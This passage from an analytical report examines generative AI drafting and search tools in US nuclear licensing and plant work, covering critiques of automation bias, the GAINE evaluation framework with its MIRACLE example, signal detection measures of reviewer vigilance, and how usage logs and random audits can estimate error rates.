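| Licence draft | One day instead of four to six weeks | None given |
| Document search at Diablo Canyon | Higher productivity in some areas, without a figure; staff had spent an estimated 15,000 hours a year searching | None given |
| Drafting safety documents at INL | A fraction of the usual time | An impression, without a count |
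| NIVA | Less time searching, without a figure | None given |

Jackson Harter is an INL scientist who builds reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate a new reactor. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Harter estimates that AI gets a writer "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and adds that the expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it. The percentage could refer to the finished text or to the work saved, but it is not an accuracy score. The remaining 10% to 30% might contain the hardest safety questions.

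The Department of Energy's trial would be fairly easy to score. Experts could list every limit, condition and assumption in the original safety analysis, then count those the draft omitted or changed and any it added. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of how well the model answers unfamiliar questions, because it was given the source document.

### The objection that writing is part of the safety work

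In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to using generative AI for licensing, even when an expert checks the output. Both support nuclear energy, according to the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants*.

A licence application is meant to make the applicant work out what can go wrong at the plant, how likely each fault is, what it would cause and how to control it. Regulators require documents that record this reasoning because the people responsible for a risk should understand and control it. An engineer who analyses a pump's minimum flow might discover, for example, that two pumps share a line. If a model writes the analysis, the company may get a convincing document without anyone having checked for such problems.

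Khlaaf and Guerra also expect errors that are hard to spot. A model can produce text that reads like a proper application but misinterprets a dose limit or omits a condition. Even experts may miss such errors because people tend to trust automated output, which researchers call automation bias. Khlaaf and Guerra think reviewing carefully enough to counter this bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

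Their most relevant evidence on fine-tuning is a 2025 NASA review of language models in safety arguments. The NASA researchers found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it. They also rejected fine-tuning as a sufficient remedy. A safety argument has to withstand new objections, and they saw no reason to expect these from a model that has learned to produce text similar to old arguments. This is an example of the problem of questions outside the training material, since the model would have to raise objections that nobody has written down yet.

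Some of the report's other evidence is weaker. It contrasts scores below 50% for GPT-4o and a Claude model on short factual questions with the 95% to 99% reliability that it says nuclear systems must reach. Those older models answered from memory, whereas a drafting tool works from supplied documents. The scores are also shares of correct answers, while the reliability figures describe how reliably plant systems work. Khlaaf and Guerra support their prediction that AI would slow reviewers down with a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. That result may not hold for licensing or for newer models.

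The argument about understanding does not depend on any error rate, so better models would not resolve it. It applies much more strongly when a model identifies the hazards itself than in the Department of Energy's trial, where a safety analysis already existed and its writers had presumably done the thinking. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* does not make this distinction and calls for the US government to ban generative AI from permitting altogether.

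### Citations, human decisions and distance from the controls

Developers point to safeguards that answer part of this criticism. NIVA cites its sources so that staff can check them. Atomic Canyon's founder told Axios that the purpose is to help workers do more, not replace them. *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, adds that NIVA and a rival product "report to humans" and have so far not been used in plant operations. This account describes current use, and the launch announcement does not list any forbidden uses.

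Software with no access to the controls cannot start or stop a pump, but an engineer could still act on a wrong figure it provides. Such software may also become more involved in plant operations, because Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant will guide staff through equipment problems and suggest possible causes, with citations for them to check before they act.

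A citation makes an invented figure easy to catch if someone opens the source. It helps less when the figure is real but comes from a superseded edition, because the figure will match the cited page. It also cannot be used to find relevant pages that the search missed.

All of these safeguards depend on people noticing errors, and the published accounts of NIVA and the licence trial do not measure how often people notice them. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating" AI outputs, but a regulator would still need to know how many errors this validation catches.

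Signal detection theory offers a way to measure this. Its inputs are the share of wrong answers that a reviewer flags (H) and the share of correct answers that the reviewer flags by mistake (F). The reviewer's ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. After months of mostly good answers, the same reviewer flags 70% and 2%. In both cases d′ is about 2.6, so the reviewer is just as skilled as before but has become more trusting, and now misses three times as many errors. More engineering training would not fix this. A plant could detect it by continuing to plant wrong answers among real ones during normal work, in safe conditions and with a correction straight afterwards.

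### GAINE, a framework for planning the tests

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by INL researchers Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to organise such checks, adapted from a framework for testing control rooms. It divides a language model's life into design (called "data" in the paper's tables), development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, developers ask whether they built the model right (verification), whether it works as intended (validation) and how it compares with alternatives (benchmarking).

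| Phase | Verification | Validation | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (data) | **Are the data correct and correctly processed?** | Do the data represent real use? | Are quality and coverage comparable? |
| Development | Are the model and its training correct? | **Does the model perform the task correctly?** | How does it compare with earlier versions and competitors? |
| Deployment | Does the system work within its guardrails? | Does it work for users on actual tasks? | **How does it compare with earlier releases?** |
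| Monitoring | Does it still operate as intended? | Does it still work for users? | Has it drifted from its past performance? |

Each cell has an automatic and a human version, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation. Developers can choose a subset according to the risk.

Boring and colleagues illustrate the framework with MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises information in the NRC's public document store. For the data, the team checked that documents were in the right categories, so that repair records were not mixed in with design documents. During development, it tested the model on general and nuclear questions. For deployment, it compared versions of the model. In one version, fine-tuning replaced general knowledge, while another kept this knowledge and added nuclear material through low-rank adaptation.

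Good automatic scores did not always match people's judgement of the tool. Boring and colleagues give no figures, so it is unclear how large the mismatch was or which version did better. The finding still agrees with the fire-code study, where automatic scores did not track experts' accuracy grades.

The example leaves out the cells that matter most for unfamiliar questions. The MIRACLE team could fill them by comparing its test questions with those staff ask, having experts grade a random sample of each month's answers, and rerunning a fixed set of questions whenever the NRC revises a document. GAINE helps a team notice that such a check is missing but does not yet specify a measure or a pass mark.

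A small change to a fine-tuned model's training data can alter its answers on other subjects, so a team may not know that an update was minor until it has run the full set of tests. This makes it risky to apply Boring and colleagues' suggestion that a minor update to a well-tested model may need only a few tests.

### What records of use can reveal

Question logs are the best source of information on how real questions differ from test questions. A team can sort the logged questions by topic, plant and form, then compare each category's share with its share of the test. If 8% of real questions describe a fault in progress and the test has none, the team has found a gap before anyone reports an error. Repeated rewordings of one question may mean the first answer didn't help.

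A revision can change the answer to a question, so the software also needs to record each answer with the model version, the passages it retrieved and their editions. When a limit changes, the team can then find everyone who received the old limit.

Each error that staff correct can become a new test question. But staff correct only what they notice, and they are least likely to notice errors on subjects they know poorly. Incident reports cover the errors with the worst consequences, but only if investigators ask whether anyone consulted the assistant. Even then, an engineer may remember a figure but forget that it came from the assistant.

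A low number of reported errors is therefore weak evidence of safety. Two invented assistants could produce the same number with very different error rates:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a year | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong answers | 50 (0.1%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Errors that staff notice | 25 | 100 |
| Errors that staff report | 10 | 10 |

A random audit can separate the two. Experts check a sample of logged answers, whether or not anyone complained, with extra answers from unfamiliar topics and plants. The audit also measures what share of errors staff report. If experts find 20 wrong answers and staff had reported only one, the estimate is 5%, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

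Even a full audit of six months of logs may include no questions from a serious emergency, because the plant may have run normally throughout. Plants already rehearse emergencies on control-room simulators. If support staff used the assistant during these exercises, the team could collect realistic emergency questions and have instructors check the assistant's responses, without anyone relying on those responses at a working reactor.
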